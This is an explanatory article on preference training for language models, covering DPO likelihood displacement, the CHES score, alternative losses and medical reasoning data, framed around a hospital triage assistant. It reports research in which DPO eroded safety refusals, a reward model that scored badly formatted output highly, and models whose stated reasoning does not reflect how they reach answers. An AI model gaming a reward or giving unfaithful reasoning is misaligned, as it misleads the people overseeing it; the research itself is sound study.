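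The difficulty can also lie in the prompt. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO training on the hardest quarter of prompts with training on random samples of the same size from the rest. The hardest prompts gave smaller gains for both models tested. A model's own answers to such prompts may all be poor, in which case it learns little even from correct preference labels.

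*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the distinction. It uses several rejected answers per prompt and weights each in proportion to *e*<sup>γ*r*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's estimated reward. With γ at 1.5, an answer rated one point above another gets about 4.5 times its weight. This emphasises the rejected answers closest in quality to the preferred one, which Pang and colleagues keep out of DPO. Zou and colleagues report an average reward margin 89% larger than those of DPO and other methods on a collection of helpful and harmless answers.

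But Zou and colleagues' loss is designed to increase the margin between chosen and rejected answers, and the average reward of the answers was only comparable with that of the other methods. A model can widen this margin without writing better answers. They also always contrast the rejected answers with the single most preferred one, which may leave fewer ties than an ordinary collection of pairs.

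On balance, the distinction between plausible errors and close calls explains a good part of the conflict, but nobody has tested it properly. A proper test would build four sets of pairs from the same prompts, varying whether the two answers have similar wording and whether one contains a definite error. It would then train the same model on each set by the same method. Until then, the hospital has good reason to sort its pairs by the clinicians' urgency labels before looking at ratings or loss. If the labels differ, the pair contains a known error and the hospital should keep it, however similar the answers look. If the labels match, the hospital can drop the pair or use the better answer as a demonstration.

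### Chat scores and dangerous cases

To support their case against filtering, Pang and colleagues claim that removing difficult pairs can harm DPO on trustworthiness tasks. They cite an experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), but that experiment filtered pairs by safety label, whether or not they were difficult to rank. It used SafeRLHF, a collection in which every answer is labelled safe or unsafe, and removed pairs whose two answers had the same label. The experiment's helpfulness score comes from a reward model and is relative to another model, Beaver.

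| Pairs used for DPO | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Filtering made the model much safer. The model became less helpful only after the researchers removed pairs in which both answers were safe. Such pairs contain no information about danger, but they can teach a triage assistant to explain itself clearly. Pairs in which both answers are unsafe, however, reward the less harmful of two bad replies. If one reply tells the patient with chest pain to wait a day and the other says to wait a week, the hospital should replace the chosen answer or drop the pair.

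Pang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Mistral scored 53.1% with DPO and 46.0% with Selective DPO. Llama scored 53.5% with DPO and 53.9% with Selective DPO.

The same experiments show that a chat score can be a poor guide to other abilities. DPO raised Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general questions, from 1.2% to 4.7%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 38.5% to 30.5%.

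Wrong labels can go unnoticed in the same way. Blair and colleagues deliberately swapped the match and the distractor in some of their training triplets. With 30% swapped, accuracy on real opinions fell by only 0.8 points, from 68.6% to 67.8%, but accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0% to 64.1%. If a triage assistant behaves similarly, mislabelled pairs could make it miss many more dangers while barely changing its routine advice.

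Neither Gao et al. nor Pang et al. tested for missed dangers, so their win rates don't show whether a hospital should filter out difficult pairs. To find out, the hospital would have to train one version of the model with those pairs and one without, then compare them on dangerous messages it hadn't used to train either version or choose the threshold.

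## Why can training on two similar answers weaken the right one?

DPO may make the chosen answer less probable even when the preference pair is labeled correctly and the rejected answer contains a clear error. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios.

Suppose the triage assistant starts with a probability of 10% for the right advice about chest pain and 10% for the antacid advice. Whole answers have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the arithmetic is the same. With β at 0.1, training could end in either of these ways:

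| | Right advice | Antacid advice | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios of +2 and −1 | 73.9% | 3.7% | 22.4% | 0.554 |
| Log-ratios of −1 and −4 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 96.1% | 0.554 |

In the last row, almost all the probability has gone to answers that were not in the pair. They might be other ways of telling the patient to call an ambulance, or advice to wait.

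In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as occurring when the average log-probability of the chosen answers is lower after training than before, even though the loss has fallen. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

### From "No" to "Yes"

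Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, many examples, models that were too small, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement happens even with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

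| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
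| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A larger drop in the preferred answer's probability doesn't necessarily do more harm. In one setting, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but it switched to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The probability of "Sure" fell less, but the result was worse because some of the probability went to "No". The harm occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues got similar results without the SFT stage, and with IPO, a related loss with a fixed target margin.

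### Why the opposite answer can gain

At each position, a language model summarises the text so far in a vector *h*, called a hidden embedding. It also has a vector *W<sub>z</sub>* for every token *z*, called the token's unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between a chosen token *c* and a rejected token *r*, DPO moves *h* in the direction *W<sub>c</sub>* − *W<sub>r</sub>*. If the token vectors stay fixed, every token's score then changes in proportion to

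$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

Invented vectors with only two numbers show how this can favour "Yes". The first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is (−2, 0) and "Never" is (−3, 1), so *W<sub>c</sub>* − *W<sub>r</sub>* is (1, −1). "Never" expresses disagreement more strongly than "No" does, and subtracting it leaves a direction that points towards agreement. Half a step in that direction has this effect:

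| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | −1 | 60% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −2 | 30% | 8% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +1 | 10% | 51% |

The update lowered the loss, since "No" is now more than five times as probable as "Never", up from twice, but the model's most probable answer has become "Yes".

In a real model the vectors have thousands of numbers, and training changes the token vectors too. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token loses probability faster when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and also when the vectors of other probable tokens are aligned with the difference between those two vectors.

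### The CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues combined them into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2, \qquad H_c = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden embedding the model computes from the prompt *x* and the answer's tokens before position *k*. *H<sub>c</sub>* is the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer, and *H<sub>r</sub>* is the sum over the rejected one. The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. The second term subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. Identical answers score 0, and very different ones usually score far below 0. A higher score predicts more displacement.

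The score also depends on answer length. If *H<sub>c</sub>* is (3, 1) and *H<sub>r</sub>* is (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A rejected answer twice as long might have an *H<sub>r</sub>* of (2, 6), which points in the same direction but raises the score to 12 − 10 = +2. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a second version of the score, which replaces each sum with an average over the answer's tokens.

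The derivation makes three simplifications. It treats the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can change freely, and it covers only the change at a given instant. It also sets a group of coefficients to one, although they can range from −2 to 2, because most of them were positive in practice.

Even so, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen answers fell more in probability in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by counting the words that differ. Computing CHES takes one pass of the model over the data and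 no training.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

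Since the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. DPO then made refusals much rarer, even on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops on the test prompts were similar. A conflict with helpfulness can't explain them, because the data contained no harmless requests and the only aim was to refuse.

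These pairs resemble "No" and "Never". Their rejected answer is usually a good refusal that the reward model happened to score lower, and making it less likely can make refusals in general less likely. Refusals fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs with two harmful answers. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues' model became much safer once they removed pairs whose two answers had the same safety label.

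A hospital could easily create the same problem. If its assistant already handles the chest-pain message well, it will probably tell the patient to call an ambulance in both sampled answers. If a clinician then prefers the warmer answer, training on that pair might make both answers less probable.

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Refusals rose above their starting level, and more than with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with larger shares refusals fell again.
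- **An SFT term.** They kept all the pairs and added the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. This prevented the drop in refusals.
- **More varied answers.** They replaced the model's own answers with SORRY-Bench's collection, which came from many different models and had human labels. The chosen answers became more probable, and refusals did not drop.

The third remedy changed the source of the answers and the labels as well as how similar the answers were, so it doesn't show which change helped. Filtering is the most direct test of the theory, but it discards at least 85% of the data. Most of the pairs it removes contain two refusals or two harmful answers, so a hospital with reliable labels could probably find many of them without computing CHES.

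"Unintentional Unalignment" does not claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and it notes that DPO has improved many models. The displacement was recognisable here because an answer either refuses or complies. In other settings, the paper's theory does not plainly identify which answers will become more likely. The paper also leaves open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following. The remedies can be less useful there. In chat tests by Pang and colleagues, adding an SFT term to every pair lowered the win rate below that of plain DPO.

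### Tool calls that differ by a few tokens

In the refusal experiment, most of the rejected answers had no real error. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, found displacement with pairs whose rejected answers did have real errors. Their models had to call software tools by naming the right function and filling in its parameters.

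They wrote a checklist of eight common errors, such as a missing parameter, an empty value or a value of the wrong type. For each tool, a language model then produced a more specific checklist with examples. They also prompted a model to change a correct call so that it contained one of the errors. In one example, the user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected answer contains the same two calls as the chosen one, but it also passes `"n": 4` to the function that calculates the area.

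When the model was trained on these pairs with DPO, the updates shrank almost to nothing and the chosen calls lost probability along with the rejected ones. Cui and colleagues argue that the two answers are so alike that their contributions to the update nearly cancel. This is only part of an explanation, because an update can still raise one option and lower the other at the token that differs, and the gradient weight is 0.5 at the start of any DPO run. The updates may also have shrunk because the model quickly learned to tell the calls apart, which made the margin large and the weight small.

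They switched to Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which compares each answer with a common reference point instead of with its partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_c\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(\ell_c - z_0))\bigr] + \lambda_r\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell_r))\bigr]$$

Here ℓ<sub>c</sub> and ℓ<sub>r</sub> are the log-ratios of the two answers, λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>r</sub> are weights, and *z*<sub>0</sub> measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Cui and colleagues assume that the chosen answer has more weight in the update than the rejected one, and show that KTO then raises the score of the correct token.

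The protection can be slight. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and *z*<sub>0</sub> at 0, the KTO loss is 0.925 for the outcome in this section's first table in which the right advice gains probability, and 0.926 for the other outcome.

With KTO, the average F1 score for choosing the right tool and parameters across five collections of tool-calling tasks rose from 64.7 to 73.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.3 to 69.6 for Llama-3-8B. But Cui and colleagues give no accuracy score for the DPO model, so the size of KTO's advantage over DPO is unknown. They also did not test SFT on the correct calls alone, which might account for much of the gain. They did test PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, and it did far worse than KTO. On one collection, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.4 with PPO and 59.2 with KTO, apparently because the reward model gave high scores to badly formatted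 output.

The experiment complicates the advice to keep every pair with a known error. A clear error makes the label reliable, but training can still lower the right answer's probability. Displacement could also have contributed to the poor DPO results of Erfanian and colleagues, whose right and wrong lines of code could differ by a single name. The hospital should still keep its chest-pain pair, but DPO without protection for the chosen answer may be the wrong way to train on it.

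### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

One group of remedies changes the DPO loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) starts from the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference. For an answer whose probability is *t* times its reference value, the usual penalty is *t* log *t*, weighted by the reference probability. This penalty is lowest at *t* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37, rather than at *t* = 1, where the probability is unchanged.

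Normally that does no harm, because the penalty covers all possible answers and their probabilities must add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. With that narrower penalty, an ideal solution cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its reference value. The proof requires some answer outside the dataset to have at least as high a reward, which is likely when the dataset has only two answers per prompt.

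Their method, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest at *t* = 1. The loss now divides β times the log-ratio by *t*. With β at 0.1, a chosen answer that falls to 37% of its reference probability reduces the margin by 0.27 instead of 0.10. A rejected answer that falls that far also increases the margin by 0.27 instead of 0.10, so the updates shrink before the answer falls much further.

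Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the untrained model, and the win rates were:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the untrained model. Chosen answers still lost probability, though less of it. The researchers proved that a penalty must be lowest at *t* = 1 or above to prevent displacement, but they did not prove that this is enough.

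### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

Other methods leave the penalty alone and reduce the influence of the rejected answer. They replace the margin in the DPO loss with

$$\beta\,[\ell_c - w\,\ell_r], \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Ordinary DPO has *w* = 1. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) lowers *w* when the rejected answer is already improbable, since reducing its probability further teaches the model little and can harm other answers. An update that lowers one token's score raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. After one large step, the probabilities are 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The second token has lost a quarter of its probability, although the update targeted only the third.

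Their gate is *w* = σ(50(*s* − 0.10)), where *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The weight is 0.99 when *s* is 0.20 but only 0.08 when *s* is 0.05. A second version looks at the answer's least probable tokens instead of its average. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on a collection of helpful and harmless conversations, and measured these changes in log-probability:

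| Training | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after longer SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift (one schedule for *w* across all pairs) | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO (fixed target for the margin) | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO (fixed target for each answer's reward) | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
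| Gate based on average token probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate based on the least probable tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less probable. DPO and DPO-Shift produced the widest gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but they did the most damage to unrelated answers and made the chosen answers far less probable. Longer SFT did not protect the chosen answers, although *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier analysis in which DPO depended strongly on its SFT starting point.

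With the gate, chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But plain DPO caused almost no displacement in LLaMA-7B, so the problem varies widely between models. The evidence on answer quality is thin. Judge models compared gated and ungated versions on 30 prompts, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, set *w* by whether the pair has already reached a target margin τ, which grows with the length of the two answers:

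$$w = \frac{\beta \ell_c - \tau}{\beta \ell_r}$$

If τ is 10, the chosen answer's reward βℓ<sub>c</sub> is +4 and the rejected answer's reward βℓ<sub>r</sub> is −10, then *w* is 0.6. While the pair is short of its target, the formula gives a value above 1, which the method caps. Huang and colleagues kept *w* between 0.3 and 0.95.

They trained models that answer questions about images, using 320,000 of their own unpublished preference pairs. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, the larger model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. The chosen answers' average reward ended near +10 with ACPO and near +2 with DPO. A positive reward means that the trained model gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. DPO had therefore lost some of its early gains here, but it had not caused displacement in Razin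 and colleagues' sense.

### Keeping close pairs out of the DPO loss

Filtering by difficulty discards risky pairs, and MixDPO turns them into demonstrations. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps them as preference pairs but trains on them differently. Its method, ComPO, sets aside pairs whose two answers have nearly the same log-probability under the reference model, and runs DPO on the rest. It then makes well over a thousand small random changes to the model's last layer and tests each one on the set-aside pairs. It moves the model towards the changes that made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. DPO doesn't require both, only that the gap between the two answers widens.

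Leaving the close pairs out of DPO training barely changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (32.9%, compared with 32.6% on all pairs), but adding a ComPO stage raised it to 35.8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on AlpacaEval 2, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% after ComPO. The runs used 30 data-centre graphics cards, which makes the method impractical for many hospitals.

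### Which remedies have been tested for safety

Razin and colleagues measured how their three remedies affect refusals, but the evidence for the newer losses comes from other tasks. Pipano and colleagues tested summaries and general chat, Huang and colleagues tested questions about images, and Chen and colleagues report mainly chat scores. Mouiche and Bahi trained on conversations about harmlessness but leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

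*Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes another approach, SafeDPO, which labels each answer in a pair as safe or unsafe. The hospital could use clinicians' urgency labels for this purpose.

For now, the hospital has better evidence for choosing its pairs carefully and adding an SFT term than for any of the newer losses. None of these methods has been tested on triage.

### What to check during training

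Before training, the hospital should count the pairs whose two answers have the same urgency label. It can also compute length-normalised CHES scores with the model it is about to train and have a clinician read the highest-scoring pairs.

During training, it should record the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, on pairs outside the training set as well as inside it. Many training programs display the loss and the margin most prominently, and both can improve throughout a run that is going wrong. In this invented example, the log-ratios and loss are for a typical pair with β at 0.1, and the last column counts errors on 100 dangerous messages that the hospital kept out of training:

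| Training step | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Loss | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 6 |
| 100 | +1 | −2 | 0.554 | 4 |
| 200 | −1 | −7 | 0.437 | 5 |
| 300 | −6 | −18 | 0.263 | 14 |

The hospital should keep the model from step 100, even though the loss is lowest at step 300. If the chosen answers lose probability early in training, the hospital should act then instead of waiting for a recovery. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

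The hospital should record the log-ratios for emergencies separately from those for routine cases, because an overall average can hide a fall in a small group. It also needs to know which answers are gaining the probability that the chosen answers lose. For each of a few dozen dangerous messages, it can track the probability of a differently worded correct answer and of a dangerous answer that is not in the training data. If the reworded correct answer becomes more likely as the chosen answer becomes less likely, the displacement is probably benign. If the dangerous answer becomes more likely, the hospital should stop the run.

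The probabilities of prepared answers cannot cover everything the assistant might write. Each saved checkpoint should therefore also generate several answers to each dangerous message, and clinicians should check the urgency of the advice. Running the same test on the SFT model from before DPO shows whether preference training has helped.

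## What do expert reasoning examples add?

A hospital that is wary of DPO could spend its clinicians' time on expert reasoning examples, which spell out the steps to an answer, instead of preference pairs.

The results so far are mixed. Adding a model's reasoning to the correct answers clearly raised medical exam scores with only one of three datasets. Clinicians' reasoning did better than a model's in a direct comparison, but with only nine test patients. In another experiment, a model's answers improved while its reasoning became much less accurate.

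### Who writes the reasoning

The hospital's clinicians could write all the reasoning themselves. They could also write a few examples and have a large model produce thousands more like them, or have a model draft the reasoning and then choose or correct the drafts.

| Source of the reasoning | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists write it | High | Narrow, or limited to cases that specialists find worth describing | Steps left out because they seem obvious |
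| A model writes it | Low | Wide, wherever there is an answer key | False claims on the way to a right answer |
| Specialists select or correct a model's drafts | In between | The cases that specialists have time to review | Mistakes that all the drafts share |

For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three doctors marked abnormal regions on brain scans, described them, graded them and agreed on the result. This took about 2,100 hours for 12,000 images, or roughly ten minutes per image. The images came from only 64 patients and covered only dementia.

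*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning that clinicians had already published. Language models turned case reports from medical journals into 14,489 questions with reasoning and a diagnosis. Four physicians checked 100 of them and found the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. But journals mostly publish rare or complicated cases, so this source provides little reasoning about ordinary chest pain.

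Models can write reasoning for any question with a known answer. For *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 about 37,000 difficult exam questions and kept the roughly 23,500 solutions whose final answer was right, without checking the steps. DeepSeek-R1 had no clinician's reasoning to follow, so the project does not show how much a few specialist examples would have helped.

A model cannot yet fully take over checking from the specialists. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that leading models fell short of human experts at labelling specialist material, and that reasoning models were not significantly better in most settings.

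### Answers alone or answers with reasoning

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets of model-written reasoning. For each dataset, they trained one version on the full examples and another on the questions and answers alone. They tested the models on 11 sets of medical questions, which a classifier had divided into those that mainly need recall and those that need several steps of reasoning. Only 32.8% fell into the reasoning group. The scores, in percent, were:

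| Training data | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 |
| medical-o1, answers only | 55.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| medical-o1, with reasoning | 56.6 | 42.1 | 51.9 |
| MedReason, answers only | 55.1 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| MedReason, with reasoning | 54.9 | 41.2 | 50.4 |
| m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 | 47.8 |
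| m23k, with reasoning | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 |

Adding the reasoning made little difference with medical-o1 and slightly hurt performance with MedReason. It helped a lot with m23k, the dataset from the m1 project, but nearly as much on recall questions as on reasoning questions. Part of that gain only made up for a loss, because the model trained on m23k's answers alone did worse than the untrained model that reasoned step by step. Thapa and colleagues point out that m23k has much longer reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4o. Its questions are different too, so the length may not be the cause.

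The results are different in mathematics. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 74.9% on school word problems after training on full solutions, but only 6.1% after training on final answers. A model needs to write down the intermediate results of a calculation, but it can answer many medical exam questions by recalling one fact. In triage, the message about chest pain mainly requires recognition, while assessing a patient with several illnesses and medicines may take more steps.

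Reasoning examples can also help without training. When Thapa and colleagues put the two most similar MedReason examples into the prompt, the model scored 52.8%, higher than after training on the whole dataset. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) found that relevant examples in the prompt helped more than SFT, which added 3.9 points, and that combining the two worked best. A hospital could try adding examples to the prompt in an afternoon, before paying clinicians to write thousands of them.

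Some developers skip reasoning examples and use reinforcement learning instead. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) reports that AlphaMed, trained by rewarding right answers, generally matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained on medical reasoning. But in Thapa and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning alone reached 54.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on m23k followed by reinforcement learning reached 58.8%.

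Evidence from finance and security is thinner. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents. A specialist finance model had an F1 score of only 15.8%, although the general model it was built from scored lower. The study concludes that training on related tasks, such as answering questions, does not teach a model to detect errors. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) trained models to find security holes in code. The results depended strongly on the choice of dataset, whether or not the examples included reasoning.

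### Clinicians' reasoning or a model's

Le-Duc and colleagues trained models on the same brain scans using the diagnosis alone, GPT-4.1's reasoning or doctors' reasoning. The doctors' reasoning raised the accuracy of three medical models by 9 to 13.5 points over the diagnosis alone, for example from 49.4% to 60.4% for ExGra-Med. Two general models gained only 2.9 and 4.5 points. The paper reports that the doctors' reasoning had an advantage of 4 to 5 points over GPT-4.1's.

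This is the most direct evidence for paying specialists, but it is weak. The 1,542 test images came from nine patients, so one unusual patient could account for much of the difference. GPT-4.1 also read the scans poorly. In one image, it described a growth pressing on the brain where the doctors saw only a slightly widened fissure. A model that writes reasoning about a patient's typed message would not have this problem.

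Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 13,092 case reports containing clinicians' reasoning about difficult cases. The model's first diagnosis was then correct in 27.8% of new cases, up from 16.1%. On 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from outside the dataset, its score rose from 7.0% to 16.9%. These are large gains, but the study did not train a model on the diagnoses alone, so seeing thousands of rare diseases might have produced them without the reasoning.

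The trained models also mentioned more of the reasons that clinicians had given. Averaged over three models, this measure rose 29% from its starting value, and accuracy over ten attempts rose 41%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) One of the three, MedReason-8B, had already been trained on generated medical reasoning. Before the new training, it mentioned 40.7% of the clinicians' reasons, less than the 45.1% mentioned by the general Llama model it was based on. Afterwards it mentioned 52.2%. It thus seems to have learned something from the clinicians' reasoning that it had not learned from the generated reasoning, though the two sets covered different cases.

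### A thousand examples or twenty-three thousand

If clinicians can check only a thousand examples, the choice of examples matters. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of two sizes. To build their selected set, they removed every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, then balanced the rest across medical fields and sources.

| Training examples | Average of ten tests | Hardest test (MedXpertQA) |
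|---|---|---|
| None, but told to reason step by step | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| 1,000 at random | 54.8% | 14.7% |
| 1,000 selected | 56.6% | 17.1% |
| 23,493 at random | 57.9% | 15.3% |
| 23,493 difficult ones | 58.8% | 18.9% |

The thousand selected examples beat the much larger random set on the hardest test, but not on average. The lead is small, and the paper's main results give the same thousand-example model 16.3% on that test. The large set of difficult questions did best both on that test and on average, so selection saved work but did not fully make up for having fewer examples.

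*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) looked for a better way to choose a thousand examples from the same dataset. It starts with the difference *v* between a model's parameters after and before training, and moves the original model further and further in that direction, with some random noise. An example counts as brittle if its loss rises steeply along the way:

$$\text{brittleness} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_n) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_1)$$

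Here θ<sub>1</sub> is the least altered model, θ<sub>n</sub> is the most altered, and 𝓛 is the loss on the first 1,000 tokens of the reasoning. The method discards easy examples, groups the rest by how their loss changes, and takes the most brittle from each group. Models trained on its selection averaged 57.7%, compared with 54.1% without any of the selection steps.

However, finding *v* requires a model already trained on the whole collection, and a poorly trained one gave worse selections. The method therefore saves little computing for a hospital that already has 23,000 generated examples, but it could still help decide which thousand examples its clinicians should read.

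Very small sets can produce large gains by teaching the model the answer format. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), training on 20 examples from each field of law raised Llama 3's score on the US bar exam from 35.8% to 52.5%. But the share of answers that the scoring program could not read fell from 30.5% before training to 1.6% after training on only ten examples per field. If the unreadable answers counted as wrong, about 51.5% of the readable ones were already right before training, so most of the gain would have come from learning the answer format and very little from learning legal reasoning.

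### Choosing among five assessments

Clinicians can select reasoning in less time than they can write it. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used selected reasoning to train models that grade psychiatric consultations. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each to grade one aspect of a consultation, such as empathy or the rigour of the diagnosis. Each model writes an assessment and gives a score from 1 to 5.

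To produce the training data, 20 language models each handled the same 200 patient cases three times in a simulated hospital. Five large models then assessed every consultation. If enough of them gave the same score, their assessments became demonstrations for SFT. If they disagreed, a clinician read all five assessments and picked the one that best matched the quality of the consultation. That assessment and any others with the same score became chosen answers for DPO, and the rest became rejected answers.

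For the hospital's chest-pain message, five models might grade the antacid advice 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a clinician picked the 1 because the advice delays urgent care, that one decision would produce four preference pairs, each pairing the 1 with one of the other grades.

The researchers tested the graders on 200 samples from 40 new cases, using only scores that three experts had agreed on. Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most.

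| Training | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 36.0% |
| SFT on assessments the models agreed on | 0.879 | 64.0% |
| Then DPO on clinicians' choices | 0.944 | 79.0% |

The DPO stage made about 30 more of the 200 scores agree with the experts'. That is a substantial gain, but the study didn't test a version in which a model made the choices, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians contributed. The study also left out samples on which experts disagreed, the kind of case where selection should matter most.

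The method can count an assessment with a bad explanation as chosen, because the assessment only needs the same score as the one the clinician picked. A hospital that wants good reasoning should have clinicians mark the explanation separately. Another limitation is that Yang and colleagues trained graders, not a model that diagnoses or advises patients.

### Reasoning that does not produce the answer

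A model can write sensible reasoning but reach its answer in another way. In that case, correcting the reasoning in the training examples may not correct the model's advice, and a clinician who reads the model's reasoning may misunderstand why it told a patient to wait.

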